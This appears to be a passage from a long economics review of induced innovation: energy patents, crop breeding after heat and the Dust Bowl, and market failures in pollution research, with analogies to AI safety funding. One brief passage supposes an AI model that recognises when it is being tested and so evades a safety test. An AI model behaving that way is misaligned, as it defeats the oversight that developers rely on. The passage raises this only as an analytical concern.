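
People new to the field normally produce more than half of clean patents, but they account for less than a third of the increase when energy prices rise. The need for specialised training is a likely reason. In a typical three-year period, only about 10 percent of energy inventors patent in both clean and other energy technologies.

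An elasticity of 0.5 therefore produces many extra patents in a large field and few in a small one. A field of 200 people that responds by 26 percent gains the equivalent of 52 more people. AI safety and capability researchers share more skills than solar and coal engineers do, so switching fields may be easier. But the response to a sudden rise in danger would at first depend mainly on existing safety researchers, whose number depends on earlier decisions.

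### Better boilers before wind turbines

High fossil fuel prices are also a reason to burn the fuel more efficiently. *The Determinants of Invention in Electricity Generation Technologies* (Lanzi, Haščič and Johnstone, 2012) covers 11 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, from 1978 to 2008. It counts only inventions registered in more than one country, which filters out many of little value.

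As the oil price rose, patents for more efficient fossil technology, such as gas turbines and boilers, first increased and then declined. Renewable patents increased throughout, and nuclear patents showed no effect. Lanzi and colleagues argue that higher fuel costs at first encourage both fossil and renewable research because any fuel saving becomes more valuable. Past a certain point, they argue, avoiding the fuel altogether is more profitable, so inventors leave fossil technology. They estimate that renewable patents overtake fossil ones only when oil prices reach about the level of the last oil shock before they wrote. The exact crossing point is uncertain because the data contain only 123 observations, but the order of these changes fits the theory.

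More efficient boilers reduce emissions per unit of electricity, but they also help coal and gas plants stay competitive. Similarly, a moderate rise in the cost of AI failures could lead developers to first improve the safeguards around their existing kind of system. They might find it worthwhile to look for a different kind only if the cost were much larger.

### What happens when the price falls again

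Energy research shrank in the 1980s. World patent counts for renewables peaked in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Lanzi and colleagues, and then stayed flat until the late 1990s. Cheaper oil does not fully explain the decline, because patenting started to fall before prices did. The American government also cut its spending on energy research sharply after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, and Popp's evidence points to a third cause, that researchers were using up the available ideas.

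The American shale gas boom is a better test, because new drilling methods made gas cheap for reasons unrelated to solar panels or wind turbines. Shale gas production rose more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) found that renewables fell from 1.9 percent of American patent applications in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. American inventors filed 2,955 green patents (renewables, nuclear and biofuels) in the United States in 2009, 1,755 in 2013 and 860 in 2016.

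Acemoglu and colleagues compared 32 countries from 1978 to 2016 to isolate the role of gas prices, with a two-year lag. The ratio of green to fossil patents had an elasticity of about 0.25 with respect to the gas price, close to Popp's figure. They treat this as a correlation, since an unmeasured factor may have affected both gas prices and the patent ratio.

That elasticity is too small to explain the collapse in the renewable share. At an elasticity of 0.25, the gas price would have had to fall by about 97 percent to take the share from 1.9 to 0.8 percent, far more than it did. Even at Dugoua and Gerarden's 0.5, it would have had to fall by 82 percent. Either inventors react more strongly to a price change they expect to last, or cheaper gas was only one cause of the collapse.

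When Dugoua and Gerarden used only the price differences caused by the shale boom, the elasticity for a simple count of patents was still about 0.5, but it rose to 0.96 when they gave more weight to frequently cited patents. They suspect that a lasting price change matters most for ambitious research. The comparison across countries leaves out anything that affected every country in the same year, including any worldwide effect of American gas.

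However, green patenting fell at about the same time in France and Germany, which have no shale gas industry, and in China. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that cheap Chinese solar panels were the main cause in America, because wind patents fell as well, but they accept that inventors may have run out of easy improvements. In *Does the Shale Gas Revolution Hinder Clean Energy Innovation?*, Lazkano, Feng and Ayasli compare North America with other regions using 337,009 patent applications. North America had 1.6 fewer green patents per fossil patent than the comparison implied. A worldwide shortage of ideas should affect all regions, so this gap strengthens the case that shale gas caused part of the decline there.

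Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal, so in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of American electricity, the gas boom lowered emissions by about 4.5 percent in the short run. But the loss of green research leaves emissions 30 to 35 percent higher in 2100 than they would have been without the boom. With the policies of 2006 to 2020, the model economy never switches to clean energy. With permanent subsidies on the scale of the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate law, it switches after a long delay.

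AI safety could have the same problem if an easy fix removed most of the visible failures but not the more serious danger. Researchers who left the field at that point might not come back quickly.

### What patent counts leave out

Nearly all of these estimates use patents to measure research, which has well-known problems. Most patents are worth very little. Companies keep some inventions secret, more so in some industries than in others, and patent law changes over time. Popp's use of shares corrects for changes that affect all fields equally, while citation weights and the multi-country rule of Lanzi and colleagues partly correct for differences in patent quality. None of these methods would correct for a change in patenting habits specific to energy, such as solar firms starting to patent ideas they had previously kept secret.

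Newell and colleagues used the Sears catalogue instead of patent counts and found that energy prices shifted the direction of technology. The response is therefore unlikely to be only a change in patent filings, though their evidence covers only household appliances.

Patent counts can overstate or understate how much research responds to energy prices. They overstate the response when firms patent ideas they already had. They can understate it if a lasting price change mainly encourages better work, because a simple count gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation. Patents also record little of what firms learn by building things at scale. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that research and development account for about 60 percent of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. Experience and larger factories also helped, and a higher energy price encourages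 both.

For AI, the more serious limitation is that inventors patent what they hope to sell. Patents can show how research responds to a price that customers pay, but they show much less about research on harms nobody pays for. AI safety researchers mostly publish papers, so comparing their field's response with these elasticities requires counting papers, staff or computing power instead.

### What a doubled price achieves

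If the price of energy doubles and stays there, Popp's elasticity implies that energy's share of patents eventually grows by a factor of 2^0.354, or 1.28. With his lag, the share is about 4 percent higher in the first year, 16 percent by the fifth and 23 percent by the tenth. The price would have to rise about sevenfold for the share to double.

This is a weak response, but research need not fall behind. The elasticity measures how much research is done each year, whereas the harm depends on accumulated knowledge. A field that has done research at a constant pace for 20 years would need another 20 to double its knowledge at that pace, or a little under 16 if it worked 28 percent faster. The price rise therefore brings the doubling forward by about four years, but knowledge would have doubled without it. Popp's figure is also for energy's share of total research, so if total research grows,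 energy research grows with it even when the price does not change.

Popp (1998), in *The Effect of New Technology on Energy Consumption*, simulated a 10 percent energy tax. At first, most of the energy savings came from firms substituting other inputs for energy. In the long run, new technology saved much more, because each year's inventions added to those of earlier years. Popp later estimated that the median energy patent saves industry $14.5 million of energy in the long run, compared with average research spending of $2.25 million per patent.

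A harm that keeps doubling is a harder case than a single jump. If the danger grows at a steady rate and research responds with an elasticity of 0.354, the stock of knowledge grows only about a third as fast as the danger. If each one percent of extra knowledge cuts risk by a fixed percentage, that cut would have to be about 2.8 percent to meet the earlier condition for level risk, which is a lot to ask. If each fixed addition to knowledge instead halves the risk, as in Gan's model, research would not have to respond at all. Constant research that delivered one halving every two years would offset a danger that doubled every two years.

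## How far research responds to damage when no policy sets a price

When heat ruins a farmer's maize, the loss acts much like a rise in an energy user's bill. It gives the farmer a reason to pay for seed that tolerates heat, even if no government has imposed a tax. Farming is therefore a closer parallel than energy to the hope that danger from AI will by itself create demand for protection.

Economists have studied this kind of response less than they have studied clean energy. In *Necessity as the Mother of Invention* (2014), Qing Miao and David Popp studied innovation across countries after natural disasters such as earthquakes, droughts and floods. In *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?* (2022, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023), Moscona and Sastry studied the slow warming of American farmland and estimated what share of the damage innovation offset.

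### Counting heat and counting seeds

Moscona and Sastry took each crop's upper temperature limit for good growth from EcoCrop, a United Nations database that draws on textbooks and expert surveys. The limits run from 17°C to 36°C, with soybeans at 33°C and cotton at 36°C, so the same summer can damage a county's soybeans but not its cotton. For each crop and county, they added up the degree days above the limit between April and October. If the limit is 30°C, one day at 35°C adds five degree days, as do five days at 31°C, and a day at 29°C adds none.

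They then averaged these figures over all the counties that grow a crop, weighted by the area planted in 1959. Because the weights are fixed, farmers who later moved a crop to cooler land do not affect the measure. The remaining variation comes from where the country happened to warm and from each crop's biology.

Moscona and Sastry counted innovation using a list of crop varieties that the US Department of Agriculture compiles from seed catalogues, journals and release notices. Patents would not have worked for seeds, because American inventors could not patent them until 1985. The list covers 69 crops in the study. They supplemented it with certificates for a weaker form of seed protection, which name the breeder, and with farming patents, which they sorted by whether the text mentions heat, drought or climate change.

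### Breeders followed the heat

Since 1960, breeders have released more new varieties of the crops that heat has hit harder. For the average crop, the rise in extreme heat led to about 20 percent more new varieties. (The offset share is also 20 percent, but it is a different figure.) Heat after 1980 does not predict how many varieties breeders released between 1950 and 1980, so the result is unlikely to reflect a long-standing tendency to work on certain crops.

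Private companies account for most of the response. The estimates for universities and public bodies are smaller, and Moscona and Sastry could not distinguish them from zero. These companies shifted breeding from one crop to another and responded more strongly for crops with a large planted area. Patents that mention heat, drought or climate change increased for the damaged crops, while other patents showed no clear change. This suggests that inventors were looking for ways to protect the crops, since a higher crop price should have encouraged all kinds of farming patents.

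Breeders responded to the heat within the same decade and continued to respond into the next. Moscona and Sastry found no sign that breeders acted before the heat came, and no response in American research to heat in the rest of the world.

### When new technology makes the damage worse

More research on a damaged crop does not guarantee less damage. In Moscona and Sastry's model, the outcome depends on whether a new technology is most useful in bad conditions (a "climate substitute") or in good ones (a "climate complement").

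Some invented numbers show the difference. An old seed yields 100 sacks in a good year and 60 in a hot one. A heat-tolerant seed yields 100 and 80, and a high-yield seed that needs ideal conditions yields 130 and 65. The heat-tolerant seed adds 20 sacks in a hot year and none in a good one, so farmers will pay more for it as hot years become more common, and breeders work on it. The high-yield seed adds 30 sacks in a good year but only 5 in a hot one, so farmers will pay less for it. If breeders know how to improve only that kind of seed, they move their research from the damaged crop to other crops.

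Prices can change this, because poor harvests make the crop scarce and expensive, which raises the value of any improvement. Breeders may then keep working on the high-yield seed. If they do, farmers harvest more in both good and hot years, but a hot year lowers the harvest by 65 sacks instead of 40, so each further hot year does more damage than before. Moscona and Sastry cite field evidence that maize in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana has become more sensitive to drought.

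A count of safety papers has the same weakness. Suppose a test catches dangerous behaviour only in models that cannot tell they are being tested. Developers who rely on it may release systems more widely and then lose more when a model recognises the test.

### From new seeds to an offset share

To find out which case applies, Moscona and Sastry compared counties. Two counties might suffer the same extra heat but grow different crops. One county's crop has also been damaged by heat in the rest of the country, so breeders have worked on it. The other's has done well elsewhere and has attracted no extra research. If the new seeds help, heat should lower land values less in the first county. They chose land values because these reflect expected profits after farmers have paid for the seed.

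They call the average heat damage to a county's crops in all other counties its "innovation exposure", and estimated

log(land price) = β × local heat + γ × innovation exposure + φ × (local heat × innovation exposure) + controls

They found a negative β and a positive φ, meaning that heat lowers land values, but less where innovation exposure is high. In the counties with the highest innovation exposure, heat had no significant effect on land values.

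They used these estimates to calculate the value of all American farmland in three situations: without the warming, with the warming but no protection from induced innovation, and with both the warming and that protection. They then calculated the offset share from the differences between these values. The table gives their results. The projections use two mid-range emissions scenarios, which would warm the continental United States by 1.8°C and 2.4°C by the end of the century. The projected losses are in addition to those from warming up to the 2010s.

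| | Loss of land value without induced innovation | Loss with it | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s to 2010s | 8.4% | 6.7% | 19.9% |
| To the 2050s, 1.8°C scenario | 12.6% | 10.7% | 15.2% |
| To the 2090s, 1.8°C scenario | 21.7% | 18.9% | 13.0% |
| To the 2050s, 2.4°C scenario | 8.8% | 7.4% | 15.8% |
| To the 2090s, 2.4°C scenario | 25.3% | 21.6% | 14.4% |

The past saving amounts to about $24 billion. The offset share has a statistical margin of 15.3 to 24.5 percent and changes little under other assumptions. If breeders could only shift research from one crop to another, the share would still be 16.2 percent. If farmers had grown today's mix of crops all along, it would be 14.5 percent.

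The projections assume that breeders will respond as strongly as before and that their seeds will work as well. Moscona and Sastry point out that the projections could be wrong in either direction, because temperatures may exceed what plants can survive or gene editing may speed up breeding. In Harvard University's *Can Tech Save Us From Worst of Climate Change Effects?*, Sastry stresses that 20 percent is far from zero, while Moscona says the data do not support the idea that technology will fully offset the damage, even in a rich country.

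To keep pace with a growing danger, research has to offset a rising share of the potential damage. Suppose the potential damage is 10 and research removes 20 percent, which leaves 8. If the potential damage doubles to 20, research has to remove 60 percent to hold the actual damage at 8. After another doubling, it has to remove 80 percent. In the projections for farmland, the share falls slightly.

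### Fitzgerald's objection

The innovation exposure in these calculations is measured by heat in other counties, not by any data on innovation. Heat serves as a proxy because it led breeders to release more varieties. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Problems with Poor Proxies*, re-analysed the data and found that this measure tracks a county's own heat almost one for one. Multiplying local heat by innovation exposure is therefore nearly the same as squaring local heat.

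That matters because the harm from heat may level off without help from breeders. The first very hot weeks can ruin a crop, but once land is too hot to grow anything, more heat does the owner no further harm. A regression that includes heat squared captures this levelling-off, and Fitzgerald found much the same pattern as Moscona and Sastry when he replaced their innovation measure with heat squared.

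Moscona and Sastry had foreseen the problem and reported that adding heat squared to their equation barely changed the results. Fitzgerald could not reproduce that check and argued that it left out a necessary term. When he added the term, the five estimates that compare only the 1950s with the 2010s fell by between 12 and 55 percent, and four of them lost statistical significance. But the two estimates that use every decade, one of which is the source of the 19.9 percent, rose by 65 and 73 percent. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that the two measures are too similar for the data to separate them reliably.

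In his other, more damaging test, Fitzgerald replaced the heat measure with actual counts of new varieties, and then of climate-related patents, for the crops each county grows. The protective effect shrank by at least 99.8 percent in standardised units, in several cases to below zero, and no estimate was statistically significant. If these results are right, the offset share is close to zero.

Direct counts can also mislead, because breeders develop many varieties for reasons unrelated to heat, and these could hide a real benefit from the few that help crops withstand it. Fitzgerald answers that the patent count, which includes only climate-related patents, shows no benefit either. He also tried to isolate the varieties and patents that heat had induced, but heat predicted the counts so weakly that the estimates are very imprecise, consistent with either no protection or a fair amount of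 it.

The critique does less to weaken the finding that research moved towards damaged crops. When Fitzgerald removed the crops with the most varieties, the response shrank by 12 to 35 percent but remained significant. When he removed the five crops with the most climate-related patents, the patent response fell by more than half and lost significance. Removing these crops is a severe test, because Moscona and Sastry had already found that breeders respond most where the market is large. Fitzgerald also suggests that the hottest counties may grow crops that are more lucrative. But crops that had always been lucrative should have attracted extra varieties before 1980 too, and the crops whose exposure to heat later rose most did not.

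Moscona and Sastry replied in the same discussion paper series with *Response to Fitzgerald (2024), "Does Innovation Mitigate Agricultural Damage from Climate Change?"* The evidence that climate damage redirected research is fairly strong. The estimate that innovation offset 20 percent of the damage is much less secure, and the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 percent.

### After the Dust Bowl

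Breeders might respond more to a visible disaster than to warming, which is gradual and easy to overlook. In the 1930s, the drought and dust storms of the Dust Bowl damaged more than 400,000 square kilometres of the American Plains. *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention* (Moscona, 2025) examines how the Dust Bowl affected research on 43 crops between 1920 and 1960. Moscona measures each crop's exposure as the share of its land that lay on the Plains and had lost more than three quarters of its topsoil.

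Before 1930, breeders treated crops alike regardless of their exposure to erosion. From the mid-1930s they released more varieties of the more exposed crops, about 18 percent more for a crop with mid-range exposure. Patents for fertilisers, pesticides and soil treatment also increased, while patents for harvesting machines did not. Crops grown on lightly eroded parts of the Plains saw no similar increase, so a general rise in Plains crops is unlikely to explain the pattern.

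The shift lasted for decades after the storms ended. One reason may be that the damage lasted, since topsoil often takes more than a century to re-form. Another may be that seed companies had already paid to set up research programmes and kept them running. Moscona found that the long-run effect came mainly from crops that had received little research before, which supports the second explanation. A similar push to a young field such as AI safety might also outlast the scare that caused it.

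Federal research stations did not shift their experiments towards the damaged crops, even in the Dust Bowl states, perhaps because they had instructions to concentrate on basic science. Scientific articles did shift towards those crops, especially articles about climate and soil. So a disaster can redirect academic science, but public laboratories may not respond if their mandate stays the same.

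Moscona also estimates that new technology greatly reduced the losses. In the counties whose crops had attracted the most research, erosion had no discernible long-run effect on land values. This test has the same design as the one Fitzgerald criticised, but uses erosion instead of heat. Moscona therefore adds a version that counts actual varieties, and gets similar results. But he uses the original erosion measure to select the relevant varieties, so if that measure affects land values in some other way, the new version has the same flaw.

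*The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl* (Hornbeck 2012) uses a different method and gives a less hopeful picture of recovery on the Plains as a whole. All the changes farmers made, including new technology, recovered less than 25 percent of the initial loss in the more eroded counties. The local economies adjusted mostly because people left.

### Farmers pay for relief, but not for a cooler climate

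Both studies look at adaptation in which the person who suffers the loss buys the remedy. A farmer who plants heat-tolerant maize keeps the extra harvest, and the seed company gets paid for the seed. All four premises from the start of this reference have a good chance of holding in such a market, because damage in the field changes which seed farmers order, and breeders respond to those orders. In Moscona and Sastry's basic model, the market steers research in the right direction but produces too little, because a seed company with a monopoly charges too much.

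Preventing an AI catastrophe is mitigation, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. The farming equivalent would be a farmer paying a power company to burn less coal, which would cool everyone's fields by an amount too small to measure. The studies of seeds give no evidence that farmers do this.

Yet cutting emissions would protect farmers more than induced innovation does. By the 2050s, American farmland would be worth 9.4 percent less on the highest of three emissions paths than on the lowest, even with induced innovation on both. On the highest path, induced innovation adds only about 3 percent of the best-case land value. Moscona and Sastry also note that innovation competes with emissions cuts, because farmers with heat-tolerant seed lose less from each extra degree of warming and so have less reason to support the cuts. Similarly, companies that learn to protect themselves against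 AI failures may become less interested in preventing them at the source.

Crop pests show how closely research follows the customer. Moscona (2023) counts about 57 patents worldwide for each pest or plant disease that occurs in the United States, and about 11 for each one that does not. Among pests confined to a single country, those in the United States have an average of 42 patents, those in India 1.9 and those in Brazil 1.0. American pests may attack more valuable crops on average, but farmers in India and Brazil also have plenty of pests, and they lack a seed and chemical industry that earns most of its money from selling to them.

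### Is 20 percent high or low for AI?

Farming is an easier case than AI. Farmers see the damage every summer, can plant two seeds side by side to see which does better, and can try again after a bad harvest. They also work in one of the richest farming countries in the world, with a large research industry. If induced innovation removes only a fifth of the damage there, it should remove less where nobody can observe the danger directly and the main beneficiaries pay nothing.

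Even more troubling, American breeders responded to heat only after it arrived. A late response still protects later harvests when the harm builds up over decades, but research that begins after a one-time catastrophe offsets none of the damage.

The 20 percent figure could also be too low, for two reasons. AI developers sometimes act on a danger before it causes harm, as several did in 2025 after testing whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. Seed companies had no comparable test for the climate of the next decade. AI developers can also change the product that creates the danger, whereas plant breeders cannot reduce the heat that damages crops.

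Safety research may also be useful more widely than new seeds are. Moscona found that Dust Bowl innovation did not raise land values outside the Plains, because breeders had designed the new varieties for damaged land on the Plains. A method for detecting deception in AI models might work on many companies' systems and be easy to copy. It might also stop working on the next generation of models, in which case its use would be as limited as that of the seeds.

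Finally, the 20 percent includes only protection that breeders developed because of the heat. It excludes what Hicks called autonomous inventions, which breeders would have made anyway. Some AI safety research would also happen even if risk were not rising.

These arguments apply to different harms. When an AI system fails its own buyer, the buyer bears the loss, as the farmer does, and the developer can fix the product, so the offset could well exceed 20 percent. For a catastrophe that falls mostly on outsiders, 20 percent is better treated as a rough upper limit on what customer demand will achieve. The rest of the offset would have to come from foresight, regulation or research with other motives.

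## Why private markets under-supply mitigation

A farmer who buys heat-tolerant seed gets most of the benefit, but when a power station burns less coal, most of the benefit goes to others, much of it to people who never buy its electricity. This is a market failure, meaning that people who each pursue their own interest leave worthwhile things undone. In *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) argue that it is one of two market failures that hold back research on cleaner technology.

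Pollution is an externality, so polluters have little reason to buy equipment that would prevent it. The inventor of that equipment also cannot keep the full value of the discovery, because knowledge spills over to others and competition pushes the price below what the equipment is worth to its users.

### How the two failures multiply

A hypothetical example shows the combined effect. Suppose factories emit 100 pollutants, and a research project on each one would produce a filter that prevents $100 million of harm. The cheapest project costs $1 million, the next $2 million, and so on up to $100 million, so every project is worth at least what it costs. A fifth of the harm falls on the factories, through corroded machines and sick workers, and the rest on their neighbours. An inventor can keep a quarter of what a filter is worth to the factories.

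Each filter is worth $20 million to the factories, because that is all it saves them. The inventor earns a quarter of this, or $5 million. Firms therefore carry out the five cheapest projects and leave the other 95 undone.

| | Inventor earns per filter | Projects funded | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither failure corrected | $5 million | 5 | $485 million |
| Inventors keep the full value | $20 million | 20 | $1,790 million |
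| Polluters pay for all the harm | $25 million | 25 | $2,175 million |
| Both corrected | $100 million | 100 | $4,950 million |

If a tax makes polluters pay for all the harm, a filter becomes worth $100 million to them, but the inventor still keeps only a quarter of that, and 75 projects go unfunded. A subsidy that covers 75 percent of research costs funds as many projects as letting inventors keep the full value would, but it leaves 80 undone because factories still have no reason to pay for their neighbours' health. The loss is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest, since firms do the cheapest projects first. With neither failure corrected, firms carry out 5 percent of the projects but achieve 10 percent of the possible net benefit.

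Jaffe and colleagues conclude that governments usually need both a price on emissions and subsidies for cleaner technology, and that the price is normally more important. A subsidy for cleaner equipment gives nobody a reason to run old equipment less, and part of it goes to people who would have bought the cleaner equipment anyway. Part of a research subsidy can also go to higher wages, because training more scientists takes years. An article in Grist, an environmental magazine, lists several studies in which a carbon price combined with research support was more cost-effective than either alone.

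### How much inventors keep

The inventor's 25 percent in the example is close to what economists have measured for research in general. The private return to research is what the company paying for it earns. The social return also includes everyone else's gains and losses.

When one company does more research, others that use similar technology learn from it, but its competitors may lose customers. If the losses were larger than the gains, companies would do too much research. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by comparing companies by the technologies they patent and the products they sell. The gains were much larger, and the social return to American companies' research was at least twice the private return.

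Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis for 1,985 companies with data up to 2015. They estimated that additional research returned 13.6 percent to the company and 57.7 percent to society. The ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to about 4 since the 1980s. One of their checks calls for some caution, because the link between a company's market value and the research of technologically similar companies shrank by two thirds when they used only the changes in research that resulted from tax credits. The effect on productivity stayed about the same.

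The inventor's share is even smaller when measured against an invention's total value. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) cites estimates that drug companies keep between 2 and 20 percent of the social value of their innovations. William Nordhaus calculated in 2004 that producers captured only about 2 percent of the gains from new technology in the American economy between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. A company that keeps 2 percent of a $10 billion discovery still earns $200 million, so some research remains profitable. But the company would lose money on a discovery worth less than fifty times its cost, even if the discovery were worth more than it cost.

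The gap between private and social returns may be especially wide for clean technology. Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2013), in *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, compared more than a million inventions in electricity generation and cars from 1950 to 2005. To measure knowledge spillovers, they counted citations from later patents, excluding inventors' citations of their own work. Clean inventions, such as electric cars and solar power, received 43 percent more citations than dirty ones, after adjusting for differences between years, patent offices and the two sectors. The knowledge can also be useful in distant fields. For example, one patent for an X-ray machine cites a patent for a device that limits the battery current in hybrid cars.

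Citations are a rough measure of what inventors learn from one another, because patent examiners add many of them and inventors often do not know the patents their applications cite. The gap remained when Dechezleprêtre and colleagues excluded the citations that examiners added. It also remained when they adapted Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to a citation from an influential patent that cites few others.

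Novelty seems to explain much of the difference. Inventions that make engines and fossil fuel plants more efficient had smaller spillovers than clean technology but larger ones than other dirty inventions. Information technology, robotics and nanotechnology had even larger spillovers than clean technology. A company that opens up a new field therefore gives away more than one that refines an old product. It may still earn more, since heavily cited inventions are often valuable, but its earnings are a poorer guide to the research's value to society.

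### Research that takes 18 years to pay

Long projects widen the gap further. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records the projects that companies decide not to start. Budish and colleagues chose cancer research because doctors classify patients by the organ where the cancer began and how far it has spread. Neglected research is therefore visible as a group of patients with few clinical trials. A company usually has to prove that its drug extends patients' lives, which takes longest for patients who would have lived for many years anyway.

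Two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011, illustrate the difference. A private company paid for a three-year trial for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for an 18-year trial for early-stage cancer.

Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 groups of cancer patients. A group whose five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, which usually means a short life expectancy, while about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

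Evidence from blood cancers suggests that early cancers don't get fewer trials just because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. Regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a blood cancer drug works, so companies do not have to wait for differences in survival. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had a little over twice as many trials as other cancers, and the number did not fall as survival improved.

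Society also prefers quick results, so a shortage of long trials does not by itself prove that companies neglect them. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private funding. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Public bodies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. The registry names no sponsor for about half of all trials, but this would distort the comparison only if the missing data were related to patients' survival.

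They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer trials. They value this loss at $89 billion, with a range of $7 billion to $172 billion. The loss includes harm from slow results that even a funder acting purely in the public interest would face.

Delay reduces private rewards more than social benefits, for two reasons. An American patent lasts 20 years from the filing date, and drug companies file before trials begin, so every year of trials uses up a year of protection. Companies may also discount future income more heavily than society does. Budish and colleagues could not tell which reason matters more.

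Their model shows how strong the effect of the patent can be. If companies discount the future exactly as society does, the share of a product's lifetime value that arrives while the patent is in force is

share = 1 − δ^(T − t)

Here T is the patent length, t is the number of years before the product goes on sale, and δ is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now, allowing for the chance that a better product will have replaced this one. With a 20-year patent and δ at 0.95, the share is 58 percent for a product that takes three years to reach the market and 10 percent for one that takes 18. If companies discount the future by a further 5 percent a year, the shares fall to 36 and 4 percent.

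The same calculation applies to the filters. Suppose inventors keep 25 percent of the value when a filter takes three years to reach the market. If it takes 18 years, and companies discount as society does, inventors keep about 4 percent. Of the $20 million that a filter is worth to factories, that is $0.8 million, less than the cheapest project costs. Firms would fund none of the 100 projects, even if each filter still prevented $100 million of harm in today's terms. If polluters paid for all the harm, firms would fund four of the projects.

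Patents matter less in many other industries. Mitigation also has a problem with time, because the income from a cleaner technology depends on the environmental policy in force when it reaches the market. Governments could announce a schedule of future policies to encourage research now, but Jaffe and colleagues doubt that companies would believe it. They also find it hard to see how markets would supply the technology to deal with a climate catastrophe, even if policy gave companies the right signals about expected costs.

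A quick measurement that reliably predicts a distant harm makes long-term research much more attractive. Drug companies won approval for most of the important heart medicines by showing that the drugs lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, long before anyone could have shown that they saved lives. The evidence that these measurements predict heart disease came from the Framingham Heart Study, which the American government funded for decades. A single company had little reason to pay for the study because its competitors would have benefited just as much. Measurements can also mislead. A drug might lower the level of a protein linked to prostate cancer without helping anyone live longer. AI developers face a similar uncertainty about safety tests.

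### When markets do supply mitigation

Companies sometimes reduce a harm without being forced to, most clearly when the harm falls on the buyer. A power company pays for the fuel it wastes, and Popp cites research showing that American electricity companies adopted more fuel-saving technology when fuel was expensive. Builders also put more insulation into new homes when energy prices were high, although installation costs mattered more. Lower emissions were a by-product of saving energy.

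This incentive weakens when one person chooses the equipment and another pays the bill. Jaffe and colleagues give the example of a landlord who decides how well to insulate a building while the tenants pay for heating. If tenants cannot tell how much they would save, the landlord cannot charge more for a well-insulated home and may not invest in the insulation.

Companies also have a reason to reduce a harm when the cleaner option is cheaper or better. A business that replaces an inefficient boiler can cut its emissions and its fuel bill. But when the US Department of Energy sent engineers to recommend energy-saving projects to small and medium-sized companies free of charge, the companies carried out only about half of the projects. Some probably wanted a higher return on their money. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest that each company may also prefer to let a competitor try a new technology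 first and learn from its experience.

Clean products may also need public support before they become cheap. Jaffe and colleagues cite an evaluation that found significant benefits from US government research on solar panels in the 1970s. But public funding can also fail. The same volume described the government's spending on breeder reactors and synthetic fuels in those years as a huge waste.

Finally, one actor may be large enough to bear most of the harm. When nitrates from farming threatened the springs of the French mineral water company Vittel, it worked with agricultural scientists to find less polluting methods and paid local farmers to adopt them. Vittel could justify the expense because it would have borne much of the loss. Governments are sometimes in a similar position because they own many buildings and vehicles, and Jaffe and colleagues note that government purchases can speed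 up the spread of a new technology. No company bears most of the harm from climate change, and even the largest country bears only part of the damage from its own emissions.

### Can consumers' values replace policy?

Buyers may also care about harm to other people. If enough of them pay extra for clean products, companies have a financial reason to make them without any new law. Philippe Aghion, Roland Bénabou, Ralf Martin and Alexandra Roulet tested this idea in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (2023). In their model, a company with a greener product than its rivals faces less price competition, so green values encourage clean research most where competition is strong.

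One study combined patents from thousands of companies in the car industry, across about 40 countries, with surveys of people's willingness to pay for environmental protection. Companies more exposed to green attitudes did more clean research, especially where competition was strong. Plausible increases in willingness to pay and competition together had about as much effect as a large rise in fuel prices.

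So consumers' values can partly substitute for a price signal, but they would have to be very strong to replace policy. If pressure from customers led the factories in the filter example to count each dollar of harm to their neighbours as a 25-cent loss of their own, a filter would be worth $40 million to them instead of $20 million. The inventor would earn $10 million, and firms would fund 10 projects instead of five. Even if the factories counted their neighbours' losses in full, firms would fund only 25 projects, because inventors would still keep only a quarter of the value.

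Much also depends on what consumers care about. Aghion, Bénabou and their co-authors assume that people want to reduce their own environmental footprint. Someone who cares only about the state of the climate has almost no reason to pay more for an electric car, because one car makes no noticeable difference. Cars are an unusually favourable case, since buyers can easily see whether a car runs on petrol or electricity, whereas few people know which steelworks or cement plant supplied the materials for their home. Stronger competition, which encourages research into clean technology, also makes cars cheaper and may put more of them on the road.

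People who care about the environment can also act as voters. Someone who would not pay $500 extra for a cleaner car may still support a $500 tax, because everyone else would have to pay it too and the combined effect would be large enough to matter.

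## What changed when governments priced or banned the harm

A tax on pollution raises polluters' costs and may lead engineers to work on different problems. Three well-studied cases help to show whether research on reducing a harm begins when people learn of the harm or when governments act on it: the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, American limits on sulphur from power stations, and the carbon market that the European Union (EU) opened in 2005.

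### Thirteen years of warnings about the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and to clean microchips. In 1974 two chemists argued that CFCs could break down the ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The US Congress banned CFCs in spray cans from 1978, and companies such as DuPont removed them from their sprays to protect their public image. Neither step cost much, because a pump could dispense the spray instead.

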